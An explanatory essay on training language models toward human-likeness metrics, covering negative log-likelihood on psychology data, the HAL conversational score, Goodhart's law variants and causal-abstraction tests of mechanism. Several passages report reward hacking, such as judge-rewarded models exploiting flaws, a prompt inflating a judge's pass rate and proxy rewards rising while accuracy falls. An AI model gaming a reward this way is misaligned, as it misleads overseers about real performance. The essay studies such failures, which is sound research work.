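# Training language models on measures of human-likeness: when the score stops measuring

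## What human-likeness metrics measure and how they become training targets

A human-likeness metric measures how closely a language model's outputs or internal activations match human data. Psychologists use such metrics to decide which models could stand in for human participants, and some researchers now train models to score better on them. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained models this way, including a small one called Qwen3-0.6B. They gave it written records of psychology experiments and measured how well it predicted what each person chose next. Then they trained it on millions of such choices and measured again, on people whose records were not used in training. Its average error fell from 0.731 to 0.528. The trained model predicts people better, but we can't tell from those two numbers whether it also works more as people do.

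### From next words to human choices

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the text "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Qwen3-0.6B has about 600 million weights.

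Pretraining sets the model's weights. The model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and at each position the training program computes the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the text above continues with "all", the loss at that point is 0.82. The program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller, specific dataset, often with the same loss. Companies usually post-train a base model into an assistant, using examples of well-followed instructions and people's preferences between competing answers.

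Experiments can also be recorded as text. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled a dataset called Psych-201, with transcripts from 208,021 people and about 25.9 million responses. In one transcript, the instructions tell the participant to press E if a word exists in English and R if it does not, and the words and key presses follow line by line. This participant pressed R for "seaplane". A model that put nearly all its probability on E, the correct key, would do badly on that line because it is scored on predicting the key the participant pressed.

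The usual score for such predictions is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability a model gave to what the person did, averaged over responses. Lower is a better fit. If there are two keys and the model gives 0.8 to the one the person pressed, the NLL for that response is 0.22. If the person had pressed the other key, it would have been 1.61, so a confident miss raises the score sharply. A model that gives 0.5 to each key gets 0.69 either way. Where a response runs over several tokens, *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) first adds up the values for its tokens. Converted back to probabilities, Oh and Gobet's two figures mean that the model's typical probability for the choice a person made rose from about 0.48 to about 0.59.

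Guessing among *k* equally likely options gives an NLL of ln *k*, which is 0.69 for two options and 1.39 for four, so averages from different collections of tasks are not comparable. The best model that Binz and colleagues tested scored 1.557 on Psych-201, for example, which can't be meaningfully compared with 0.528. Even the best possible model can't reach zero when people's choices are partly random. If someone picks the left-hand option 80% of the time, at random, the best possible model of that person averages 0.50.

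### The metric, the data and the property

The person who favours the left also shows that a model can score well without capturing what the score is meant to measure. A model reaches the best possible NLL by always giving "left" a probability of 0.8, even if it doesn't represent why the person prefers the left, which might be habit or a memory of past winnings.

NLL is the metric, the human data are the recorded responses of particular people in particular experiments, and the property is what researchers hope the metric indicates. Some researchers want accurate forecasts of behaviour, while others want a model that arrives at its choices as a person does. A low NLL on new people is close to direct evidence of accurate forecasting, but it is a proxy for a human-like decision process. *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (2026), which presents a model with a very good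 fit to human choices, treats that fit as necessary but not sufficient for a model of human cognition. Similarly, Oh and Gobet say that their own models do not specify a mechanism or explain how a choice comes about.

NLL on choices is one metric among many. They fall roughly into four kinds.

| Kind of metric | What researchers compare | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choices and judgements | They compare the answers a model predicts with the answers people gave. | NLL on the key presses in the word test |
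| Process features | They compare statistics of how the model and people work through a task. | How often each repeats a choice after a win |
| Reading times and ratings | They check whether quantities computed from a model track how long people spend on words, or how people rate them. | Whether readers slow down at words to which the model gave a low probability |
| Internal geometry | They compare distances between a model's internal responses to a set of items with distances derived from human data. | Whether "lion" lies nearer to "tiger" than to "banjo" in both |

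Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA) are two common ways to reduce a comparison of geometry to one number. The distances can come from a model's answers as well as from its activations, the values a network computes on the way to its output. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 models which of two things was more similar to a third. They used 35,000 judgements from each model to build its map of 128 everyday concepts, then measured how well that map could be rotated and scaled onto one built from human judgements.

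The same design choice can raise a model's score on one human-likeness metric and lower it on another. Studdiford and colleagues found that models with instruction tuning, a common form of post-training, matched the human map significantly better than models without it. Binz and colleagues found that instruction tuning made models worse at predicting human responses, by an average effect size of 0.11 standard deviations, and that other forms of post-training did too. The tests may explain part of the disagreement. Studdiford and colleagues had the models reply with only the name of an item, and instruction tuning teaches models to follow instructions like that. Still, a developer who wanted a "more human-like" model would have to decide which property mattered before picking a score, because the two findings support opposite choices about instruction tuning.

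### How a metric becomes a target

A training target is a quantity that training, or selection among models, is set up to improve. A metric can become one in three ways.

The most direct way to make a metric a training target is to use it as the loss. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) and cross-entropy loss are the same formula, so this takes almost no engineering. Oh and Gobet fine-tuned on Psych-101, a set of 10.7 million choices that earlier researchers had used to train a much larger model, Centaur. They counted the loss only on the tokens that record a human response, so better predictions of the instructions did not lower it. Training therefore lowered the same quantity they later reported, though they computed the reported score on other people's choices. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) extends the method across tasks. The model reads one person's record in a first task, and training lowers its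 NLL on the same person's choices in a second. The evaluation also uses NLL, on held-out participants and on held-out tasks. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) point out in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that training a neural network makes a measure the target by definition. These cases are distinctive because the measure is also the evidence of human-likeness.

Some metrics do not work as a loss because they score a whole reply or conversation and give no token-by-token signal. Developers can use these metrics as a reward. The model produces text, the metric scores it, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that evaluation metrics and reward models do essentially the same job, since both score the quality of generated text. He writes that researchers regularly validated a new metric and then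 tried it as a reward. BLEURT, a learned metric for generated text, went from validation to being tried as a reward within about a year.

The clearest example for human-likeness is HAL, short for Human Aligning LLMs. Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, began with transcripts of a Turing test, in which an investigator chats with a person and an AI and then decides which is the person. They kept 557 of these games and had OpenAI's GPT-5 compare the two conversations in each, guess which partner was human and give reasons. They condensed 2,735 reasons into 32 conversational traits. GPT-5 then rated every conversation from 1 to 5 on each trait, and a logistic regression learned how much weight each trait deserved for telling the humans from the AIs. The final score uses 16 traits. It is a weighted sum,

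HumanLikeness = A₁W₁ + A₂W₂ + … + A₁₆W₁₆ + b,

where the A's are the ratings, the W's the learned weights and b a constant.

This score worked well as a measure before anyone trained on it. It separated people from AIs with about 77% accuracy in cross-validation, compared with 55% for the investigators in the original games. On 146 conversations from an unrelated study of cancer communication, a randomly chosen human–human conversation outscored a randomly chosen human–AI one about nine times in ten. The heaviest weight, 1.37, is for keeping replies brief and casual, and small typos get 0.71, but "natural, idiomatic phrasing" oddly gets −0.73. Hasan and colleagues explain that the regression kept whatever traits separated humans from AIs in that dataset, whether or not they counted in favour of being human. So the score is good at detecting a certain style of online chat, but it would be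 a stretch to call it a description of how people converse.

They then used the score as a training target. For each of 1,800 invented patients, they generated seven conversations, scored them all, and formed 7,175 pairs in which one conversation scored clearly higher. They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one. The score rose in all seven models they trained, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Because the score is a sum of named traits, they could see which traits contributed to the rise. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the largest change was in brief, casual replies, the trait with the most weight. That model's ratings on several traits also bunched together, so its conversations became more alike.

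Hasan and colleagues also tested their model with human judges. They asked 69 people to play a doctor, chat with two simulated patients side by side and say which felt more human. Over 326 comparisons, the HAL version of the 14-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 61.8%, its own base version 53.6% and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini 34.3%. Each rate has a sampling error of around three points, so the gain over the base version is only suggestive. It is also unclear what the judges were responding to. Of the 55 who later described their criteria, 22 mentioned brevity, the cue the training had pushed hardest on. Training a model on a cue that people use is a real success if the aim is to seem human in a chat, but the result is weak evidence of any deeper resemblance.

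Other rewards rely on a second language model as the judge. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, reward a simulated user according to how hard its reply is to distinguish from the real user's, given that user's history. They report better results than from training the simulator to match the user's actual reply, and human raters agreed. *Echo-N1* (2025) describes a reward given whenever a judge model rated a reply as more likely human than machine-made. It reports severe reward hacking with off-the-shelf judges, even as the reward kept rising. Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting its flaws, without the behaviour it was meant to encourage.

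The third route, selection, is the easiest to overlook because the score may never be used in a training step. A developer saves copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and keeps the one with the best human-likeness score, or tries thirty models and publishes the one that scores best. In a mild example, Oh and Gobet started from base models because Binz and colleagues had found that these predict people better than post-trained ones. A human-likeness score had therefore influenced their choice of models before fine-tuning began, and they later tested the fine-tuned models on part of Psych-201, the dataset behind that finding. A single choice between two types of model can do little harm, but repeated selection over many models and rounds could do more. Gehrmann relays the same worry about public leaderboards, where developers may fit their models to whatever raises their ranking.

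All three routes are subject to Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart put forward in 1975. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its familiar wording in *‘Improving ratings’*, her 1997 article on university audit: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart was writing about monetary policy. As Thomas and Uminsky recount, central banks in the early 1970s tried to control inflation by targeting quantities that had moved reliably with it, and in most cases the relationship then broke down. In *What is Goodhart's Law?*, Steele (1999) limits the law to regularities that were genuine but depended on the arrangements in force when the data were collected.

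A low NLL on human choices may be a regularity of that sort. If a model has only read general text, a close match with people's choices is some evidence of a wider resemblance, because nobody trained the model to match them. Once someone has, the training itself could explain the match, and it is less clear what a good score shows. HAL's judges, who never saw the score, also tended to find the trained model more human, so Strathern's wording is too sweeping if taken literally.

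## How optimising a score weakens its link to the goal

Optimising a measure can weaken its link to the goal in several ways. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the term Goodhart effect for cases where optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. It describes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Sometimes the goal still improves, though by less than the score, and sometimes it gets worse while the score rises.

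### Four ways the link can break

The regressional variant comes from noise. If a metric equals the goal plus random error, choosing the highest scorer selects partly for the goal and partly for lucky error. Suppose a developer tests thirty checkpoints on the same 200 people and keeps the one with the lowest NLL. That checkpoint is probably better than most, but it probably also suited those 200 people by chance, so it will tend to do a little worse on the next 200. Manheim and Garrabrant think this variant is unavoidable because every inexact metric has some error to select.

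In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes the score into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. For example, HAL's score rewards brevity, but a model that answered everything with one word would be briefer than the people in the original chats without being more human-like. Manheim and Garrabrant suggest that the metric may have been too simple a fit, which only shows outside the observed range, or that the world may work differently beyond some point. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes extremal effects as harder to anticipate because behaviour can change abruptly.

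Causal effects arise when someone intervenes on a system in a way that raises the metric without advancing the goal. People who type in a hurry make small typos, so a typo is some evidence that a person wrote the text, and HAL's score rewards it. Training can teach a model to produce typos without making it more like a person in any other way. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher trains general test-taking skill. Pupils may then do better on two different tests, but their scores on one become a poorer guide to their scores on the other. Fine-tuning on transcripts could likewise weaken the link between a model's scores on two psychology tasks written in the same format, even as both scores rise.

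The adversarial variant requires a second agent with its own aims. For example, a company that sells simulated participants and knows which benchmark its customers consult has a reason to tune its model to that benchmark. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, argues that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful. It also questions whether Goodhart's original law was about regressional effects. The second objection is historically fair, but regressional effects still matter to anyone reading a score.

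Ordinary gradient training can produce the regressional, extremal and causal variants without anyone intending to cheat. A training step favours whatever improves the score, whether the improvement comes from progress towards the goal or from a flaw in the metric. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that the optimiser can exploit a flaw without representing it, because repeatedly favouring high-scoring outputs is enough. Choosing among finished checkpoints does not change the models, so it can produce regressional and extremal effects but not causal ones. Adversarial effects arise when a developer has a stake in the score, or when a model is capable enough to manipulate its own evaluation.

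### When part of the score is error

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work with a very simple model,

M = G + error,

where M is the score and G is the goal. In most of their results the error is independent of G. They represent optimisation as selection: discard every candidate except the top fraction by M, then see what G looks like among those that remain. The candidates could be checkpoints or whole models.

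Let G and the error both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. M then has a variance of 2 and a correlation of 0.71 with G. The top 1 in 1,000 values of a standard normal quantity average 3.37, so the top 1 in 1,000 candidates by M average 3.37 × √2, or 4.76. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of a score to credit to the goal. When both averages are zero it reduces to

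expected G = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error)).

The two variances are equal here, so the selected candidates average 2.38 on G, and the other 2.38 points of their score are error. The real gain is still large, since a developer who could select on G directly would have reached only 3.37.

Selection also weakens the correlation between M and G. Within that top thousandth it is about 0.25, down from 0.71 among all candidates, so M ranks the finalists poorly. Tighter selection still raises G, and the best one in a million average 7.00 on M and 3.50 on G. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this the benign case, because the correlation goes to zero while the goal keeps rising.

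The outcome depends heavily on how often very large errors occur. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are rare but not vanishingly rare, as with a power law. Suppose G lies between 0 and 1 and the chance of an error above *x* shrinks in proportion to *x* to the power −2.5. To score above 10, the best possible candidate needs an error above 9 and the worst needs one above 10, so the best is only 1.3 times as likely to score that high. With a standard normal error, it would be about 15,000 times as likely. If the threshold rises to 100, the best candidate is only 1.03 times as likely as the worst to pass it under the power law, and we can infer almost nothing from a very high score except that the error was huge.

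| Goal | Error | Average goal among top scorers as selection tightens |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | It keeps rising, by less than the score. |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | It rises and then levels off. |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | It rises, then falls back to the average of all candidates. |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail than the goal's | It keeps rising, and the score becomes an excellent guide. |

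In the third case, M and G become negatively correlated among the top scorers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain that the higher the minimum a power-law error has to reach, the further it exceeds that minimum on average. Candidates with a low G need a larger error to pass the score threshold, so on average they overshoot it by more and end up with higher scores.

The outcome can be worse if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of G, but has its heaviest tail where G is lowest. As selection on M gets stronger, the selected candidates then get worse without limit.

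Contamination could give a human-likeness score a heavy-tailed error. A few models might have had the test participants' own records in their pretraining text, and would predict those people extremely well whether or not they resembled them. A developer will probably not encounter such a model when comparing five, but may well choose one when searching through five thousand. NLL can't fall below zero, so the error is limited, unlike in the theorems, but contaminated models could still fill the top of the ranking.

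### Scores that rise while the goal falls

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model describes selection from a fixed set of candidates. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the effect of optimising a proxy more and more strongly. They used small simulated worlds, such as grids of at most 14 by 14 squares that an agent moves around. For each world they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two to make proxies that resembled it to varying degrees. Then they optimised each proxy with increasing pressure and recorded the true reward, which rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

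In their geometric explanation, each possible way of behaving is a point in a many-sided solid, and each reward function is a direction. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, an agent that starts in the interior and moves in the proxy's direction improves on both until it reaches a face of the solid. It can then raise the proxy only by moving along that face, which may lower the true reward. Each further face changes the agent's direction again, so the true reward may start to fall there instead. This is less likely when the angle between the two rewards is small.

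These were toy worlds with random rewards, so the 19.3% can't be carried over to language models. The pattern can, and Gao and colleagues had found it in language models a year earlier. They let a large reward model stand in for human judges, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and optimised against the smaller ones. In one version, the language model wrote *n* answers and the small reward model picked its favourite. The true reward followed the curve

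R = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the chosen answers had moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. This curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Normally distributed noise could not have produced the fall, as the formula for the normal case shows, so Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal effects.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same curve with language models as judges. In *Rubric Dropout*, they trained models to satisfy a weaker judge that marked answers against a checklist, and had a stronger judge from another company mark the same kind of answers every 20 steps. On a medical benchmark, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%. On a science benchmark, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about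 46%. The stronger judge also makes mistakes, but Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias would shift its whole curve up or down and could not make it fall while the weaker judge's curve rose.

Performance on the goal can also fall or stay flat while the score rises. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a decline in accuracy with no visible rise before it, in a model trained on legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45, the model's proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 0.50 to 0.33. Wahi describes a revised prompt that raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, while precision at finding defects did not change.

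None of these experiments used a human-likeness metric as the training target. They make it reasonable to expect a peak when someone does use one, but they don't show where it would be. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because that would require knowing how the error is distributed, and hence knowing the goal exactly. They also claim that continued optimisation of general-purpose AI will plausibly, by default, make performance on the goal fall, and they call for a limit on optimisation. Their argument about the breaking point seems right, and it applies to human-likeness as well. Their claim about the default is weaker, because it extends theorems about particular distributions to systems whose distributions nobody has measured, and most runs in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments showed no drop.

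### Overfitting, shortcuts and incomplete metrics

A poor result after training on human data may have any of three explanations, which people often confuse. The model may have overfitted to a sample of people, learned a shortcut, or scored perfectly on a metric that leaves something out. More human data helps much more with some of these problems than with others.

In an experiment where people choose repeatedly between two slot machines, one participant might happen to switch on the seventh trial, and a large enough model can memorise that. Its NLL for that participant falls, but its predictions for everyone else don't improve. This is overfitting, which Gao and colleagues regard as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample and the goal is the score on the whole population. Adding participants fixes this, because individual quirks average out while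 shared habits remain. Memorised quirks can't explain the drop in NLL that Oh and Gobet found, since they measured it on new people.

The cure can be slow. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied reward models trained on pairwise preferences. They found that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log N, K),

where N is the number of comparisons and K is how far training may move the model from its starting point. If K is not the constraint, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by a factor of only about 1.4. Training on recorded choices may follow a different law. Their experiments also isolate the sampling problem, because the model that supplied the preferences also defined the true reward. With real people, as Gao and colleagues note, labels can differ from what the labeller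 actually wants, and a larger sample of the same labels would leave that gap open.

Suppose that in every transcript the better slot machine is on the J key. People come to prefer J because it pays more. A model can predict this by raising the probability of J as the trials go by, without using the payouts. This shortcut works just as well for new participants in the same experiment, so data from a million more of them would not expose it. Transcripts in which the better machine changes keys would penalise the shortcut, so the variety of the data matters more here than the amount. Maier and colleagues argue that some such failures will persist however large the dataset, because any finite sample is consistent with far more wrong rules than right ones and neural networks tend to favour simple rules. They cite an image model that had learned to associate insects with foliage and could fail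 when an insect appeared against another background.

Finally, a model trained flawlessly on unlimited, varied data would give exactly the right probability to every choice in every situation. Its NLL would be perfect, but, as with the person who favoured the left-hand option, that wouldn't show how the model arrives at its probabilities. If the goal is a human-like process, the metric is incomplete, and more data on the same kind of choices can't complete it. A researcher would have to change the metric to measure something else.

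Developers sometimes notice that a score leaves something out and correct for it. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes simulated users scored by a classifier that compares selected features of their conversations with those of real users. A simulator could get a high average score by repeating one very human style, so the method adds a second term that rewards the simulated users for differing from one another. HAL's score has no such term, and Hasan and colleagues saw variation shrink on several traits. The extra term fixes one known gap, but features that the classifier never receives still don't affect the score.

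### When the goal improves too

Machine learning depends on optimising imperfect proxies, and this often works. Someone who fine-tunes on human choices can fairly argue that a flawed metric may still lead to a better model, and theory supports this under certain conditions.

Optimising a metric is safest when it ranks candidates exactly as the goal does. Wahi's example is a score that is always too high by the same constant, which is inaccurate but harmless to optimise. Aouad and colleagues describe a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues that, apart from trivial cases, only a proxy that ranks candidates identically to the goal is unhackable. Without an identical ranking, there is no general guarantee that raising the score will advance the goal, though it can still be likely.

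The odds are good when very large errors are very rare. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal and show that, if both are normal, G grows in proportion to M with the coefficient

(Var(G) + Cov) / (Var(G) + Var(error) + 2Cov),

where Cov is the covariance between the goal and the error. They prove that the goal keeps rising whenever it varies more than the error does. In fact the coefficient is positive whenever M and G were positively correlated to start with, so in this setting a metric that was any use before optimisation continues to pull the goal upwards. A heavy-tailed error can still be harmless if the goal has a heavier tail.

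Moderate optimisation pressure also helps. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, both judges' scores rose together for about 240 steps, so stopping there would have kept a real improvement. They also reduced the later decline by dropping a random 30–50% of the checklist from each training step, so that no single item was rewarded consistently. On the science benchmark, this cut the fall from 21.5 points to 16.4 at best. Karwowski and colleagues tested a stopping rule that needs only an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. It prevented the drop in every experiment but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, because it stops training as soon as performance on any goal within that angle could start to fall.

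Forecasting new people's choices in a familiar kind of experiment plausibly meets these conditions, because most of the error there is sampling error, which shrinks as more people are sampled. If the goal is a human-like process, researchers don't know how the error behaves or how far the metric diverges from the goal, so they can't tell whether the conditions hold.

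## Same answers, same geometry, same causes

We can't judge whether a trained model works the way people do until we define what that means. Discussions of human-likeness often conflate three different relations between a model and people.

A model matches people's outputs on a set of inputs if it gives the same answers they do, or assigns each answer the same probability that people choose it. It matches their representational geometry if items that produce similar internal responses in the model also produce similar internal responses in people. It shares their causal structure if a single description of variables and mechanisms fits both. Each variable in the description has a counterpart in the model and in people, and changing that counterpart has the same effect in both on the other variables and on the output.

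Causal structure depends on the level of description. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) places the biochemistry of a brain or the raw numbers in a network at one extreme and observable behaviour at the other. The algorithmic level, a term from the vision scientist David Marr, lies between them and describes the steps that turn an input into an output. A mechanical adding machine and a child adding on paper may both carry the one, despite their physical differences. Saying that two systems have the same causal structure therefore means little without specifying the level. Two systems that share causal structure at a given level also give the same outputs at that level, but neither matching outputs nor matching geometry guarantees shared causal structure.

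### A model that ignores intent

People assign blame based on both what someone meant to do and what happened. *The behavioral and neural basis of empathic blame* (Patil, Calò and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two drunk drivers who fall asleep at the wheel. One hits a tree and the other hits a person, and they face very different penalties.

Psychologists separate the two influences by varying them independently. *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction* (Leloup, Dongo Miletich and colleagues, 2016) gave 72 students short stories and asked how many punishment tokens, from 0 to 6, the main character deserved. In one story, Steve puts a box on a shelf above his colleague Nathan. The table shows the four versions of this story, the average number of tokens students gave over many stories of each kind, and the predictions of an imaginary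 model that uses only the outcome.

| Case | What Steve believes | What happens | People's average | Outcome-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | The shelf will hold | It holds | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Intentional harm | The shelf will break | It breaks and hurts Nathan | 4.47 | 4.47 |
| Accidental harm | The shelf will hold | It breaks and hurts Nathan | 1.55 | 4.47 |
| Attempted harm | The shelf will break | It holds | 2.90 | 0.39 |

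Suppose the training data contain only neutral stories and intentional harms, so that bad intent and bad outcomes always occur together. The outcome-only model then predicts the average judgement perfectly. As with the slot-machine shortcut, testing on new people and new stories of the same two kinds would not reveal that the model ignores intent. When a story has only bad intent or only a bad outcome, the model is inaccurate. Its predictions are 2.92 tokens too harsh for accidents and 2.51 tokens too lenient for failed attempts.

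A model that used only intent, or one that combined both factors, would fit the training cases just as well. The intent-only model would do better on the remaining cases, with errors of 1.16 and 1.57 tokens, but the training data don't favor it. A real language model would be unlikely to ignore intent so completely, because its pretraining text includes accounts of accidents and failed attempts. The example shows only that perfect agreement on one set of cases is compatible with several causal structures.

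### Similar geometry, different causes

Comparing only the distances between a model's internal states can't show whether it reaches its answers the way people do. Imagine a network with two internal numbers, one for intent and one for outcome, each either 0 or 1. The four kinds of story then sit at the corners of a square. Suppose people's internal responses, however we measure them, also form a square. An RSA comparison would then show a perfect match across all four cases.

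The last step of the network might still use only the outcome number. The network would then represent Steve's intent without using it, so it would assign as severe a punishment to accidents as to deliberate harm. On the two kinds of story in the training data, this network would match people in both outputs and geometry. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) helps explain why by relating several similarity scores to what a simple linear readout could recover from a system's activity. Such a score reflects the information available in the activity, which the rest of the network may not use.

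Systems can also share an algorithm without sharing a geometry. The same work cites recurrent networks with different architectures that performed a task in similar ways but had different representational geometries. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) used RSA to compare pairs of small networks, many of which were trained to output two features of varying difficulty. Two networks that both computed whether a sum was odd or even scored as less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only simple linear features.

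*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) notes that different similarity metrics, such as RSA and CKA, can lead to qualitatively different conclusions about which systems are alike.

### Changing one thing at a time

We can investigate causes directly by changing one factor in the input and keeping the rest fixed. When Steve's belief changes from harmless to harmful, people add 2.92 tokens if the shelf breaks and 2.51 if it holds, while the outcome-only model adds none. When the outcome changes from the shelf holding to the shelf breaking, people add 1.57 tokens if Steve meant harm and 1.16 if he didn't, while the model adds 4.08 in both cases.

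A cognitive theory can make finer predictions. Patil and colleagues found in two behavioural studies that outcomes matter more when people assign punishment than when they judge whether an act was wrong. A model that judges as people do should therefore respond less to a broken shelf when asked whether the act was wrong than when asked how much to punish it. But this test would not be decisive, because the difference did not appear in the ratings from their brain-scanning study, which asked about blame and acceptability.

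*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) describes a test of this sort on GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both long since superseded. The researchers varied whether a harm was a means to an end or a side effect, and whether it was avoidable. People found avoidable harms used as a means less permissible and more intentional, and Claude 2.1 showed a similar pattern. But its ratings of intention and permissibility were less closely related than people's. Comparing only average ratings would have missed that difference.

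Changing the input shows which factors affect the answer, but not how the network combines them. One network might work out intent and outcome separately and then weigh them. Another might classify the story as one of the four kinds and look up a number for that kind. Both would respond identically to every change in the table.

An interchange intervention can distinguish these networks. It runs a network on one input while setting some of its internal activations to the values they take on another input.

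1. Researchers write down the algorithm they think people use. Let I be 1 if Steve meant harm and 0 if not, and let O be 1 if harm occurred and 0 if not. This rule reproduces all four human averages: tokens = 0.39 + 2.51 I + 1.16 O + 0.41 I × O.
2. They propose an alignment, which is a claim about where the network holds each variable. A variable need not correspond to a single artificial neuron. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) aligns each one with a set of directions in the network's activity, found by rotating the space of activations.
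3. They run the network on a failed attempt and record the activity that supposedly holds I.
4. They run it on an accident, replace that activity with the recorded values, and read the new answer.

The algorithm now has I = 1 from the failed attempt and O = 1 from the accident, so it predicts 4.47 tokens. The accident alone gets 1.55 and the failed attempt alone gets 2.90, so the network can't pass by repeating either answer. If the lookup network holds only a code for the kind of story, swapping that code would produce 2.90.

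*Interpretability at Scale* defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of such swaps on which the algorithm and the network give the same output. The informative swaps are the ones that should change the answer, because the network can match the algorithm on the others even if the swapped part does nothing. Suppose a network answers all four kinds of story correctly, but the researchers have picked a part that has no effect on the answer. If half their swaps are between stories with the same intent, the algorithm predicts no change on those swaps, and the network scores 50%.

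A failed swap is also ambiguous, because the network may hold the variable somewhere else. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives an example where matching swaps in an algorithm and a network have different effects under a given alignment. Researchers can search for a better alignment, but the search optimises the same score, so they should report accuracy on swaps not used in the search.

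The method uses recorded values instead of arbitrary ones. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that it may be more natural for neural networks to have their internal variables set only to values that arise in the model. An arbitrary value could put the network into a state that no story produces, and we might then learn little from its answer about how it normally works.

Causal structure can also be a training target. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) aims to train a network so that its internal structure implements a chosen algorithm. This target is much closer to the property of interest than a score on answers, because a network that gave the right result on every possible swap would have that structure. But training covers only some swaps, and the theory of human thinking that supplies the algorithm may be wrong.

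### What researchers can't do to a person

Researchers can change a story for a person as easily as for a model, but they can't perform the internal swap on a person. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can measure and manipulate every internal variable of a neural network exactly, which is impossible with a brain. Nobody can record a reader's representation of Steve's intent and copy it into the same reader's brain during another story without changing the representation of the outcome.

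The nearest human experiments disrupt a whole brain region. In *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial stimulation*, Young, Camprodon and colleagues (2010) applied magnetic pulses to an area behind the right ear that is active when people think about others' beliefs. Participants then relied less on what the character in the story believed and judged failed attempts to do harm more leniently. This is causal evidence that people use intent in moral judgement. But the pulses disturb the area's activity without setting it to a known value, and the area may have several roles in such judgements.

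Later results are hard to reconcile with a simple account. Leloup and colleagues passed a weak electric current through the same area and found no effect on judgements of failed attempts. Their first experiment suggested that people blamed accidents slightly more under the current, but the effect was just short of significance. The second experiment used a stronger current and asked about punishment, and the average punishment for accidents fell from 1.52 tokens to 1.18.

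A claim that a model and people share a causal structure therefore means that both implement the same algorithm. Researchers can test this quite precisely in the network, but in people they have to infer it from behaviour and much coarser interventions. So a perfect score on swaps shows that the model agrees with a cognitive theory, and it is evidence that the model is like people only as far as the theory is right.

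### From a good fit to a human-like mechanism

Much of the debate about this inference concerns Centaur, the large language model fine-tuned on Psych-101. The argument from its fit to a human-like mechanism would run roughly like this:

1. The model predicts people's responses in an experiment very well.
2. Those responses depend on a particular cognitive mechanism.
3. A model without a similar mechanism would be unlikely to predict them so well.
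4. Therefore, the model probably has a similar mechanism.

Few people defend the argument in such a simple form. Centaur's developers originally called it a unified model of human cognition but tempered the claim on publication, as Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) note in *Not Even Wrong*. Still, anyone who treats a low NLL as a sign of human-like thinking relies on a similar argument.

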